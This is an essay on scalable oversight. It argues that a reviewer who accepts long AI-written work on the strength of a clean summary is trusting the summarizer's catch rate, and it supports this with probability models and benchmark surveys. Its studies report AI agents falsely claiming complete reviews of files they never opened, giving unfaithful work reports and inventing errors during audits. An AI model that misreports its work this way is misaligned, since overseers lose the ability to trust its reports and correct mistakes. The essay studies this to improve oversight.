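# Why AI summaries move the verification burden onto trusting the summarizer

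## What does a reviewer give up by reading a summary instead of the work?

AI systems now write reports, computer programs, mathematical proofs and whole bodies of research, often faster than the people responsible for that work can read it. Someone still has to decide whether to publish each piece, build it into a product, act on its recommendation or send it back. People often cope by having an AI system summarize the work and basing their decision on the summary. A *long output* is a piece of work that is too long to reasonably read in full. The *reviewer* is the person who must accept it, reject it or act on it. The *summarizer* is the AI system that writes the summary, and it may be the same system that produced the work.

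### Why people read the summary

The change in volume is easiest to see at the companies that build AI. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026. A typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic points out that lines of code overstate the gain in useful work, but they are roughly the right measure of a reviewer's workload, because a reviewer has to read them. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

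*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, wrote that staff have "no choice but to ask another astra to read/use the outputs" of the first, Astra being an OpenAI model. These remarks come from only two people, but the paper also found that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code had gone up while the number of human review comments per line had gone down. Similarly, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) says that AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, produce intermediate actions and results faster than their users can meaningfully review them.

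Suppose a company must decide whether to deploy its next model, based on 10,000 research artefacts (papers, experiment logs, intermediate results) that AI agents have produced on whether the model is safe. Reading them at an hour each would take one person about five working years, so the company will naturally want a summary. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), describes a research programme that would put a developer in roughly this position. Each generation of AI agents does safety research on the next, and the results feed into an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not covertly pursuing a goal of its own. The paper argues that this assessment could be badly wrong even if no agent is trying to sabotage the research, because the research will contain systematic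 errors that nobody has detected.

### The decisive error

In a hypothetical case, a bank is deciding whether to lend to a company, and an AI system has written an audit report of 1,000 passages on the company's finances. The report recommends the loan based on one figure in passage 640, which puts the debts due within the year at $4 million. The true amount is $40 million. Passage 640 cites the loan contract, and anyone who compared the two would see the mistake at once. The other 999 passages have no errors of their own.

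The figure in passage 640 is a *decisive error*, meaning a single error that would change the reviewer's decision if the reviewer knew of it. An error's size alone does not make it decisive. If the bank would still have lent against $40 million of debt, the same error would not be decisive. A much larger misstatement elsewhere in the report would not be decisive either if no decision depended on it.

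Reading a small sample of the work is a good way to detect a widespread flaw but a poor way to find a single decisive error. Suppose the audit system had been careless throughout, so that one passage in ten cited a document that did not support it. A loan officer who checked the citations in twenty random passages would have about an 88 percent chance of finding at least one bad citation, and would then know to distrust the report. The same sample would have only a 2 percent chance of including the decisive error in passage 640.

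Real work fails in this way. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems, and the next day it withdrew three of them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and the construction that two dependent papers used. Three withdrawals out of 722 are not evidence that the collection was poor, but the quality of the rest would not have helped a mathematician who planned to build on one of those three papers.

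Bowkis and colleagues also describe safety assessments that go wrong even though each piece of research is correct within its stated uncertainty. The pieces share assumptions and methods, and whoever combines them misjudges how correlated their uncertainties are. Unlike the error in passage 640, this mistake isn't in any single passage, which presumably makes it harder to report in a summary. The argument about summaries doesn't depend on this harder case, because it already applies when an error is plain and in one place.

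### Learning from a summary and judging by it

People use summaries for two purposes, and a summary can serve one well while failing at the other. The loan officer may want to understand what the audit covered, how the company earns its money, and which passages deserve a closer look. A summary that misses the mistake in passage 640 can still mostly serve this purpose, since the officer learns one wrong fact among many right ones.

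The officer may instead want to know whether the report is sound enough to lend on. Only the one wrong fact matters for that decision, so a summary that misses it has failed, however informative it is. Summaries are still valuable for learning, but this argument is about using them as grounds for deciding that work is sound.

People use the same text to learn about the work and to check it, so a reader who feels well informed may easily feel that some checking has taken place. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers who oversee coding agents similarly and habitually treat the agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do. Reading the plan is a good way to learn what the agent intends, but the plan is weak evidence of what the agent did.

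### Digests, problem lists and work reports

The short account that reaches the reviewer can be any of three things, and its silence about passage 640 means something different in each.

A neutral digest restates what the work contains. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) scores summaries on whether they capture the points that a knowledgeable reader of the source would consider essential and make only accurate claims, which gives a fair idea of what people ask of a digest. A digest of the audit might read: "Debts due within the year come to $4 million; the report recommends the loan." Its writer wasn't told to look for mistakes, so the digest repeats the one in the audit.

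A problem list comes from a search for defects. Anthropic uses an automated Claude reviewer that checks proposed changes to the company's code for bugs, security flaws and other defects before anyone can merge the changes. Researchers have also tried AI reviewers on scientific papers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written reviews of papers from Nature-family journals, lists 37 instances in which the AI reviewer reported missing information that the paper did supply, for example in another section or in the supplementary material. Such a report is a *false alarm*, and the human reviewer has to spend time checking it. According to the study, these instances arise because the system summarizes material that is too long for the AI reviewer to hold at once and loses information, so the problem list can itself depend on a summary that nobody has checked.

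A work report is an AI agent's account of its own work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) observe that this report often becomes the main account of what the agent changed and established, since developers rarely follow each step. In one of their cases, a user asked an agent to repair a database that kept failing because tables were missing. The agent added code to create the tables and reported that they would now exist before anything tried to use them. But the new code discarded all of its own instructions because each block began with a comment. The user found out by restarting the server and seeing the same errors.

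The paper then samples 435 work reports from real sessions between developers and agents, and classifies 37 percent as containing at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or did not support. That is a high rate, but some of those claims will have been minor, and an agent can describe good work inaccurately.

A problem list is also an implicit work report, because whoever receives it normally assumes that the summarizer read the whole work. That assumption is often false. In the scenarios that *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) covers, agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9 percent of runs. Most of the incomplete runs (between 59 and 96 percent, depending on the model) ended in a misleading report, in which the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. If the bank's summarizer lists no problem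 with passage 640, it may have checked the figure and missed the mistake, or it may never have opened the passage.

### Faithful, complete and still no help

Researchers who evaluate summaries usually distinguish between a *faithful* summary, in which everything is true of the source, and a *complete* one, which contains what matters in the source. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that a factually supported summary may still exclude a decision, qualification, quantity or condition that the source's meaning depends on. A reader can check a false statement by comparing it with the source. An *omission*, meaning something the reviewer needed that the summary or the work itself leaves out, is harder to check because there is no text to compare.

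The digest of the audit report is faithful, because passage 640 does put the debts at $4 million. It is also complete by ordinary standards, since it includes the key figure and the recommendation. But it would still lead the bank into a bad loan, because the figure in passage 640 is false. Faithfulness and ordinary completeness only measure the summary against the report. To protect the bank, the summary would have to include the fact that the figure is false, which appears nowhere in the report's 1,000 passages. A reviewer judging soundness therefore needs a summary that covers the errors in the work as well as its contents. A summarizer can copy the contents, but it has to find the errors before it can report them, which in this example means opening the loan contract.

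### The argument in four sentences

A long output may contain a decisive error in any passage. A reviewer who reads only the summary will learn of that error only if the summarizer found and reported it. Otherwise, the reviewer gets a *clean summary*, one with no decisive error listed, just as they would if the work were sound. A reviewer who accepts the work because its summary is clean is trusting the summarizer to have caught any such error, and has not verified the work.

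The value of that trust depends on the summarizer's *catch rate*, the probability that it finds and reports a decisive error when one is present. With a catch rate of 80 percent, the bank's summarizer would give the faulty audit a clean summary one time in five. The officer who reads only the summary avoids reading 1,000 passages but gives up any first-hand evidence about passage 640, and has to rely on whatever evidence exists about the summarizer.

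A reviewer who relies on an AI summary is in the same position as a bank director who relies on a human auditor. Directors aren't expected to recheck every ledger, but they usually have grounds for trusting the auditor, such as a professional qualification, a track record or liability for mistakes. The argument is compatible with trusting an AI summarizer on comparable grounds, as long as those grounds come from something other than the summary itself.

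### A problem in scalable oversight

The question belongs to *scalable oversight*, the study of how people can supervise AI work that they cannot fully check. Bodkin and colleagues trace two definitions of the term. Amodei and colleagues used it in 2016 to mean using limited human oversight effectively when training AI systems. Bowman and colleagues used it in 2022 to mean supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

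Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) already raised both worries in *AI safety via debate*, which proposes having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. They wrote that an answer may have a flaw too subtle for a human to detect, and that an answer may also be too large to show to one. The mistake in passage 640 is easy to detect, but it goes unnoticed because nobody looks there. Bodkin and colleagues think that volume could overwhelm human oversight long before AI systems write things that experts cannot understand. If they are right, errors like the one in passage 640 are the more pressing concern.

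Researchers were already using summaries for oversight in 2021, when Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI published *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. They trained a version of the language model GPT-3 to summarize whole novels by summarizing sections and then summarizing the summaries. People could judge the results quickly because they did not have to read the books. The researchers estimated that having people read each book in full would have cost more than fifty times as much per judgement. The summaries matched human-written ones for about 5 percent of the books, and the researchers acknowledged that they "often leave out important details". A lost detail made the summary worse but did no further harm, because nobody was using the summary to decide whether the novel was correct.

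## When does a summary save review time without letting more errors through?

The case against treating a clean summary as verification rests on three premises.

1. The reviewer opens the work only where the summary reports a problem, and gets a clean summary if the summarizer misses a decisive error or leaves it out.
2. The reviewer usually gets a clean summary of sound work as well.
3. A clean summary is evidence of sound work only to the extent that sound work produces clean summaries more often than faulty work does.

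How much a reviewer should trust a summary that reports no errors depends on how often the summarizer catches decisive errors, and the reviewer can't tell that from the summary alone.

Premise 3 is the ordinary rule for weighing test results. Avoiding the conclusion requires changing the situation in premise 1, for example by having the reviewer open some passages anyway, or by producing the work in a form that a computer can check.

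*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output where mistakes have serious consequences, makes the same argument. It considers having AI decide whether a text is accurate or a piece of code is secure, and objects that "the correctness of an AI judgment must in turn be established". The AI's judgment can still be useful, and we can calculate how much a summary that reports no problems is worth.

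### The risk behind a clean summary

Suppose the bank commissions 1,000 audit reports and 100 of them contain a decisive error. The summarizer catches 70 percent of these errors, so 70 faulty reports come with a warning and 30 come with a clean summary. It also raises a false alarm on 10 percent of the 900 sound reports, which leaves 810 with clean summaries. The bank therefore receives 840 clean summaries, and 30 of them, or 3.6 percent, belong to faulty reports.

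In general, let *p* be the probability that an output contains a decisive error, *s* the catch rate, and *f* the probability that the summarizer raises a false alarm on a sound output. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that there is a decisive error behind a clean summary:

risk = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

With *p* and *f* both at 10 percent, the risk without any summary would be 10 percent. A catch rate of 95 percent would reduce it to 0.6 percent, while a catch rate of 30 percent would reduce it only to 8.0 percent, so the bank would learn very little from the second summarizer.

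The formula also covers the neutral digest, whose writer never looks for errors. Both *s* and *f* are then zero, so the risk after reading the digest is still *p*. The risk also stays at *p* whenever *s* equals *f*, because the summarizer is then as likely to warn about sound work as about faulty work.

The risk also depends on the quality of the work. If half of the audit reports contained a decisive error, a report given a clean summary by the summarizer that catches 70 percent would still have a 25 percent chance of containing one. A bank that had learned to trust this summarizer on careful audits would be wrong to trust its clean summaries of careless ones as much.

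Whether 3.6 percent is low enough depends on the stakes. Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, models readers who can ignore a paper, spend effort verifying it, or trust it unchecked. If using a correct result is worth *V* and using an incorrect one does damage *D*, trusting is better than ignoring only when the paper is correct with probability at least D/(V + D). Suppose a bad loan costs the bank 19 times what a good one earns. The bank should then lend on a clean summary only if the report is at least 95 percent likely to be sound. That likelihood is 96.4 percent with a catch rate of 70 percent, which is high enough, but only 92.0 percent with a catch rate of 30 percent.

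### Ten hours of reading against forty minutes

The bank could instead have a loan officer read each report in full and check the figures against their sources. Suppose this takes ten hours per report and catches 80 percent of decisive errors. Reading a summary takes half an hour, plus one hour to investigate each warning. The table compares the two approaches over 100 reports, ten of which contain a decisive error.

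| Check | Officer's hours | Decisive errors accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Full read, catching 80% | 1,000 | 2 |
| Summary, catch rate 95% | 68.5 | 0.5 |
| Summary, catch rate 70% | 66 | 3 |
| Summary, catch rate 30% | 62 | 7 |
| No review | 0 | 10 |

The summary's catch rate, *s*, hardly affects the time saved, because the officer would spend only an hour and a half on each report even if every summary came with a warning. But it strongly affects how many errors the officer accepts. With summaries, a fraction p(1 − s) of outputs get through with an undetected error, compared with p(1 − r) for full reads with catch rate *r*. On these figures, a summary always saves time, but it avoids letting more errors through only if *s* is at least as high as *r*, which is 80 percent here.

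Now suppose the bank believes that its summarizer catches 70 percent of decisive errors when it actually catches 30 percent. The officer has fewer warnings to investigate, so each report takes about 37 minutes instead of 40, but undetected errors rise from 3 percent of reports to 7 percent. A clean summary looks the same in both cases, and the slightly faster reviews give the officer no reason to suspect a problem.

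The bank can't identify a worse summarizer just by counting the warnings that turn out to be right. With the worse summarizer, the officer would confirm three errors per hundred reports instead of seven. But a summarizer that catches 70 percent would also lead to three if only 4.3 percent of the reports were faulty. The bank sees only the product of *p* and *s*, so it needs another test of the summarizer to tell whether the count is low because the audits are good or because the summarizer misses errors.

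Both catch rates are realistic. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers, and the best AI system caught 71 while the worst caught 30. The rate can also vary widely within one system. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the same coding agent caught 61 to 73 percent of planted errors with structured instructions and 29 to 34 percent when it reviewed in free form.

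A bank might reasonably accept a few more errors in return for a large saving of time. To measure that trade, Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, asks anyone who claims that AI saves time to report both the share of working time saved and the change in *escaped defects*, meaning defects that remain in the finished work. Dividing the time saved per task by the extra escaped defects per task gives a *break-even defect cost*. If dealing with a defect later takes more time than this, the saving isn't worth it.

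With a catch rate of 70 percent, the bank saves 9.34 hours per report and accepts one extra error per hundred reports, so the summary saves time overall if an undetected error takes less than 934 hours to fix. With a catch rate of 30 percent, that limit falls to about 188 hours. If an undetected error takes 500 hours to fix, the summary saves time at the 70 percent rate the bank believes in but loses time at the real rate of 30 percent.

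### Human readers miss errors too

One objection is that this comparison overrates human reading, because people who read the whole work also miss errors. *Keep calm and carry on* describes an experiment in which researchers planted nine major errors in each of three papers and sent them to reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*, who found about 2.6 to 3 of the nine on average. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* covers a trial of reviewer training at the same journal in which a review took just under two hours on average, so the reviewers who missed the planted errors were probably not just skimming.

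People who check AI-written work often miss its errors. PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes a study in which 20 primary care physicians edited AI drafts of replies to patients. Four of the 18 drafts contained errors, and at least 13 physicians missed each of them. The drafts were short, so length can't explain the misses. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), contractors who spent a median of 50 minutes on a review caught far fewer planted bugs than two AI critics did, although the paper notes that these contractors don't represent the best possible human performance.

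If a full read by the loan officer caught only 30 percent of decisive errors, 7 percent of all reports would get through with an undetected error. A summary that caught 70 percent would then be both faster and safer. A fair comparison treats both checks as imperfect, and the summary may well be the better one.

But the figure from the *BMJ* experiment doesn't apply directly to the bank. A reviewer who has found three serious errors in a paper already has grounds to reject it and little reason to look for the other six, so the chance of finding a single decisive error could be higher than one in three. It could also be lower, since a paper with nine major errors gives a reader more reason to be suspicious than a report with one.

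A loan officer who reads a whole audit and finds no problems is relying on their own catch rate, the share of problems they notice, which few people have ever measured. If the officer reads a summary instead, the decision depends on the summarizer's catch rate. That is an improvement if the summarizer's rate is higher, but the bank can only know this if it has some evidence about both.

Two checks with equal catch rates can also miss different errors. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compares human and AI reviews of the instruction files that tell coding agents how to work on a project. Formatting made up 19.0 percent of the AI reviewers' comments and 2.8 percent of the human reviewers' comments, while missing content made up 5.4 percent of the AI comments and 24.6 percent of the human ones. In 78 percent of cases where both reviewed the same AI-written file, people raised a concern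 that the AI had missed. Many of those concerns were probably too minor to change anyone's decision, but the pattern matters for a bank whose main worry is a debt that the audit leaves out. The bank would need the summarizer's catch rate for omissions, because an average over all kinds of error could be misleading.

### What the figures assume

The calculation assumes that each output has at most one decisive error, that the officer can settle whether a warning is right within an hour, and that the officer always settles it correctly. The last assumption looks optimistic given the physicians' results, although checking a specific claim about a specific passage is much easier than looking for an unknown error.

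The formula also assumes that a summarizer that misses the decisive error raises no other warning. If false alarms were as likely on faulty reports as on sound ones, some of the 30 missed errors would come with a warning about something harmless. The officer would investigate that warning, clear it, and accept the report. The chance that a report with a clean summary is faulty would fall slightly, from 3.6 to 3.2 percent, but the bank would still accept three faulty reports per hundred.

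A more basic assumption is that *p*, *s* and *f* are meaningful for the case at hand. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which is about lawyers' use of AI, describes the rate at which people catch incorrect output as the most critical rate. But it also argues that statistical methods do not apply to a generated document, because the document is a particular piece of writing and not a sample from a population, so a judgment about one output doesn't generalize to others.

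This seems too strong for a bank that receives hundreds of similar audits, because the bank can estimate how often its summarizer catches errors in them. It is more convincing for one-off work, such as the safety case for a new type of AI system, where it's unclear which earlier outputs are similar enough to count. Even in a large collection, *s* is an average over easy and hard-to-find errors, and errors may cluster in the passages where the summarizer is weakest.

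### A warning needs very little space

The shortness of summaries doesn't explain the missed errors, because a warning takes little space. A page can't hold the content of 1,000 passages, but a warning only has to identify the passage with the error. That takes about 10 bits of information, the equivalent of ten yes-or-no questions that each halve the remaining possibilities. In practice, the three digits "640" are enough. A useful warning would also say what is wrong, for example that the loan contract puts the debts at $40 million, and would still fit on one line.

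Finding the wrong passage takes the most work, because the summarizer has to check the report's figures against their sources. Doubling the report to 2,000 passages would roughly double the checking but add only one bit to the pointer that identifies the wrong passage. A longer summary could describe more of the report, but it wouldn't help the summarizer find the error.

A summary can omit or misstate rules because it is too short or because the summarizer hasn't worked them out. *Oversight of automated research via summarisation* describes an experiment with invented languages that shows the difference. A strong AI model worked out a language's grammar from 100 translated examples and wrote a short summary of the rules, which a weaker model then used to judge whether new translations were correct. The weaker model's accuracy rose with the length of the summary, but only up to about 300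 tokens, or a few short paragraphs. In one language, with a limit of 150 tokens, Claude Opus 4.8 stated all five rules correctly. Claude Haiku 4.5 got four of the five wrong or left them out, even though it used only 92 of its 150 tokens, because it hadn't worked out the rules. The task is very different from auditing, but the summarizers in it ran short of space only below 150 tokens, where every model started to drop rules.

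A summarizer may find an error and still not report it. It may treat the $4 million as a harmless slip, or lack the information that the loan depends on that figure. Instructions can make a large difference to what it reports. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested an AI judge that compares clinical notes with consultation transcripts. Its original instructions included the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line didn't help, and the judge flagged 13.1 percent of the notes that had an omission. When told outright to report omissions, it flagged 25.6 percent, with the same false-alarm rate of 12.1 percent. The new instruction may have helped the judge find more omissions as well as report more of them, but the improvement came without any change in the space available.

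Even the better version would be a poor safeguard. If one note in ten had a serious omission, a clean verdict from the judge would lower the risk of one from 10 percent to 9.9 percent under the weaker instructions and to 8.6 percent under the stronger ones. Pointers also work least well for omissions, because there is no passage to point to. The summarizer has to work out what should have been there and then describe what is missing, which takes a sentence or two.

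Since warnings are short and fairly quick to check, it often makes sense to have a summarizer flag possible errors freely. Suppose the bank's summarizer could catch 85 percent of decisive errors if it also raised false alarms on 40 percent of sound reports. The officer would spend about 57 minutes per report, and only 1.5 percent of reports would get through with an undetected error. Both figures are still better than those for the ten-hour read, provided the officer keeps investigating warnings properly after many have turned out to be false.

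### How hard should a checker look?

So far we have treated the summarizer's catch rate as fixed. But any checker, human or AI, catches more errors by looking longer, and has to decide when to stop. Lijo models that decision for a worker who receives an AI draft.

The draft contains a defect with probability *q*. The time needed to find a defect follows an exponential distribution with mean κ minutes, so the worker finds it within *V* minutes of checking with probability 1 − e^(−V/κ). Repairing a defect takes *R* minutes, and letting it through does damage equivalent to *c* minutes, where *c* is larger than *R*. The worker wants to minimize the total of checking time, repair time and later damage.

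After *V* minutes of checking, the chance that the draft has a defect the worker hasn't found is q·e^(−V/κ). Another minute of checking finds such a defect with probability of about 1/κ and saves c − R minutes. The worker should therefore stop when the chance of an unfound defect has fallen to κ/(c − R), a threshold that Lijo writes as q†. The best checking time is then:

V* = κ ln(q/q†), or zero if q is already below q†

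In Lijo's example, κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, and q† is about 0.85 percent. If 10 percent of drafts are defective, the worker should check each for about 12 minutes. If the AI improves and only 1 percent are defective, the worker should check each for less than a minute. In both cases, about 0.85 percent of drafts go out with a defect. In this model, a better AI reduces checking time but not the share of drafts that go out with a defect, until it is so good that checking is no longer worthwhile.

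This complicates the idea of a summarizer with a known catch rate. The worker in the example catches about 92 percent of defects when drafts are poor and 15 percent when drafts are good, with the same skill in both cases. Both rates reflect sensible choices given the costs. But a catch rate measured on error-filled test documents could greatly overstate the share of errors a checker catches in real work they expect to be good.

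The trouble starts when the worker's belief about the drafts is wrong. Suppose the worker thinks defects are *m* times rarer than they are. As long as the worker still does some checking, this saves κ ln m minutes of checking and multiplies the escaped defects by *m*. The extra defects number (m − 1)q† per draft, and each adds a net cost of c − R, which comes to κ(m − 1) minutes. The overall loss is therefore:

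κ(m − 1 − ln m)

In Lijo's example, a worker who trusts the AI ten times too much appears to save about 12 minutes per draft but loses 33.5 minutes once the damage is counted. A worker who trusts it ten times too little loses only about 7 minutes, so an unsure checker should lean towards distrust.

These formulas depend on strong assumptions: each draft has at most one defect that matters, repairs always work, there are no false alarms, and the worker commits to a checking time in advance. The logarithmic formula also requires the exponential search law. But Lijo proves the qualitative result for any relationship between effort and detection: a worker who trusts the AI too much never checks more and never lets fewer defects through.

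Lijo's model also assumes that the worker cares about later damage, which a real worker might not. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) study a similar model in which the worker and the institution weigh success, failure and effort differently. A worker can then rationally hand a task to AI and check the output less than the institution would want. For example, a loan officer who gets credit for clearing reports quickly, and no blame for a default three years later, has a reason to accept clean summaries. Huang and colleagues also find that very small differences in workers' ability to verify can lead one worker to check the AI's output and another to accept it unread.

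### An AI reviewer with the wrong expectations

Lijo tested the prediction about over-trust on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. The reviewer checked one-page briefs that gave three figures for each of three companies, taken from their financial filings. Each brief had either no error or one planted wrong figure. The reviewer could look up only one line of a filing at a time, so checking a whole brief took nine lookups. It was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, which made a full check worthwhile whenever more than 4.5 percent of briefs were wrong.

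In the main comparison, the reviewer saw the same 40 briefs under different instructions, and 12 of the briefs contained a wrong figure. When Lijo gave it the true error rate of 30 percent, it caught all 12. When Lijo told it the rate was 3 percent, it made seven fewer lookups on average, with none in 29 of the 40 reviews, and let a wrong figure through in 9 of the 40 briefs. By the times given in its instructions, this saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but caused 135 minutes of damage.

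One false number in the instructions cut the catch rate from 100 percent to 25 percent. The reviewer was as skilled as before, since it corrected the wrong figure every time it looked up a line that exposed it. Errors got through only when it opened no such line. Lijo also tried an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the 3 percent figure unverified but then checked nothing, and wrong figures got through in 17.5 percent of briefs.

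The experiment tested a single AI model on one simple kind of document, with planted errors. An AI that follows the costs in its prompt is doing what its user asked, but users could easily recreate this failure without meaning to. If a company tells its summarizer that the audit system is highly reliable, even just as background, the summarizer may take that as an instruction not to look for errors.

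A reviewer is sometimes right to expect few errors, and then checking is a waste. Claude Haiku 5.5, the AI that drafted the briefs, made no errors of its own in 140 of them. In a separate test, the reviewer checked every line of 20 unaltered drafts and found nothing to correct. Drafting with Haiku and reviewing with Sonnet cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the briefs alone, and took 3.2 times as long.

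Lijo calculates that 140 clean briefs are enough to conclude with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 2.1 percent of such briefs are wrong. That is below the 4.5 percent at which a full check becomes worth doing, so the review could have been skipped. Where errors are more serious, it takes more evidence to justify skipping the check. The worker whose threshold is 0.85 percent would need 352 drafts of the same kind, all checked and free of errors.

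## How often do AI systems find a decisive error and report it?

To catch the error in passage 640, the bank's summarizer has to get through three stages. It has to read the passage, together with the loan contract that gives the true figure. It has to recognize that $4 million is wrong and that the mistake matters. Then it has to report the mistake in the summary. The catch rate is the product of three probabilities:

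catch rate = P(reads the evidence) × P(recognizes the error, having read it) × P(reports the error, having recognized it)

A summarizer that succeeds 90 percent of the time at each of three stages has a catch rate of only 73 percent. Where the failures happen also matters, because an agent that skips files needs a different remedy from one that reads the contract and misses the error. Most studies measure only what ends up in the final report. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* is more informative because it also tracks what each agent read.

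### Much of the work goes unread

The paper describes OverclaimBench, a set of five review jobs for AI agents. In each job, the agent gets a collection of 100 to 519 files and has to write a one-page brief, for example on whether a payments service is ready for release or whether 240 mathematical proofs are fit to sign off. The researchers planted one to four defects in each collection, such as a fraud alarm with its response switched off. They tested twelve models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5, three versions of GPT-5.6, Grok-4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and ran nearly all of them 20 times on each job.

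In 67.9 percent of runs, the agent left at least one file unread, even though a file counted as read if a single line unique to it reached the agent. Every line reached the agent in only 19.3 percent of runs. Context limits don't explain this for the eight proprietary models, because each collection fitted within their context windows (the amount of text a model can hold at once).

Across all the models, 80.4 percent of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, and in 52.8 percent the agent falsely claimed a complete review. One agent running Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of 240 proofs, wrote that it had read all of them in full, and missed all three planted errors. An agent running Claude Opus 5 reported honestly on the same job. It wrote that it had read 74 proofs line by line and called a large group of unread ones "the main gap in what I'm telling you". It found two of the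 three errors.

When an agent had read every line needed to identify a defect, it reported the defect 83.2 percent of the time. When it had read only some or none of those lines, it reported the defect 1.8 percent of the time. Each run gave the agent one chance to report each defect in the collection, and across all runs the agents reported the defect in 1,718 of 3,420 chances, or about 50 percent. These figures imply that agents had read the full evidence in about 60 percent of cases, and that incomplete reading accounted for about four in five of the misses.

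### What happens when agents share out the reading

An obvious remedy is to make the agent divide up the files. In a separate experiment with six models, the researchers required agents in 600 runs to hand parts of the review to *subagents*, other AI agents that they direct. In another 600 runs, they told agents to do everything themselves.

| Model | Lines read alone | Lines read with subagents | Defects reported alone | Defects reported with subagents |
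|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.6% | 82.6% | 27.7% | 53.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 87.3% | 98.9% | 69.7% | 95.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 67.3% | 97.6% | 54.7% | 75.7% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 67.6% | 86.8% | 44.7% | 58.7% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 56.4% | 72.2% | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 65.7% | 86.0% | 61.7% | 82.7% |
| All six | 67.0% | 87.3% | 49.9% | 69.6% |

Every model read more lines and caught more defects with subagents. Catch rates run from 28 to 96 percent, almost exactly the range between the worst and best summarizers in the bank's example. One instruction moved Claude Opus 5 from the middle of that range to the top. But thorough reading doesn't guarantee a high catch rate. Claude Fable 5 read 97.6 percent of the lines with subagents and still failed to report about a quarter of the defects.

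Delegation also did not make agents more open about the remaining gaps. Among reviews that still left files unread, the misleading share rose from 80.7 to 93.8 percent. But far fewer reviews left files unread, so misleading reports fell from 46 percent of all runs to about 30 percent.

The researchers warn against applying their rates to all work by AI agents. They tested only five jobs, and they used large collections with scattered evidence because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the jobs by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against it. These are good reasons not to expect agents to leave files unread in 67.9 percent of a bank's audits. They weaken the contrast between 83.2 and 1.8 percent much less, since an agent in any setting will struggle to report a defect it has no evidence of.

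AI models can miss far more errors when they check many papers at once. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), researchers planted 450 errors in 150 academic papers and had an AI model search for them. The model found 50 percent when it received one paper at a time, 60 percent in small batches and 2.8 percent in large batches. It didn't report that it had failed to process the large batches, and instead confidently listed errors that appeared in none of the papers, including a "telepathic squirrel", which resembled the absurd phrases the researchers had planted.

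### Recognizing an error after reading it

Researchers usually test recognition by giving a model one scientific paper, short enough to read in full, and asking it to look for errors. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test, built from papers accepted at a machine-learning conference. GPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out a paper's main claims and altered the text to invalidate one of them, so these errors are close to decisive. Five models then named up to ten suspicious excerpts in each of the 713 altered papers. GPT 5 did best, including the right excerpt for 39.1 percent of papers. DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 reached 35.2 percent, while Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 19.8 and 23.4 percent.

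These rates are low partly because of how the errors were selected. After a model inserted an error, a fresh copy of the same model searched the altered paper, and Xi and colleagues discarded the error if the copy found it. GPT 5 found 53 percent of its own errors at this step, and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 47 percent. The 39.1 percent therefore applies to errors that one capable model had already missed, and GPT 5 would probably have caught a larger share of ordinary errors.

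A newer test uses a less selective mix of errors. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted false claims, faulty reasoning, flawed experiments and small changes to formulas and numbers in papers from eight fields, including econometrics and genomics. The best combination of model and review system, GPT-5.5 in OpenAIReview, caught 71.6 percent of the errors. OpenAIReview goes through a paper passage by passage, comparing each with its neighbours and a running summary of the paper so far. When GPT-5.5 reviewed the whole paper from a single prompt, it caught 59.8 percent. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 68.1 percent with OpenAIReview and 54.3 percent without it, and four smaller models caught between 33.0 and 55.8 percent with it. Together, the six models caught 83.3 percent.

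The two tests differ so much in difficulty that the rise from 39.1 to 71.6 percent doesn't measure a year's progress. Newer models also aren't always better at this task. In Litvak's test with 100 planted errors, Claude Opus 4.8 with extended thinking caught 52, while the older Opus 4.6 caught 59. Nguyen and colleagues ran all their models without a reasoning mode, so GPT-5.5 might have scored higher than 71.6 percent with one.

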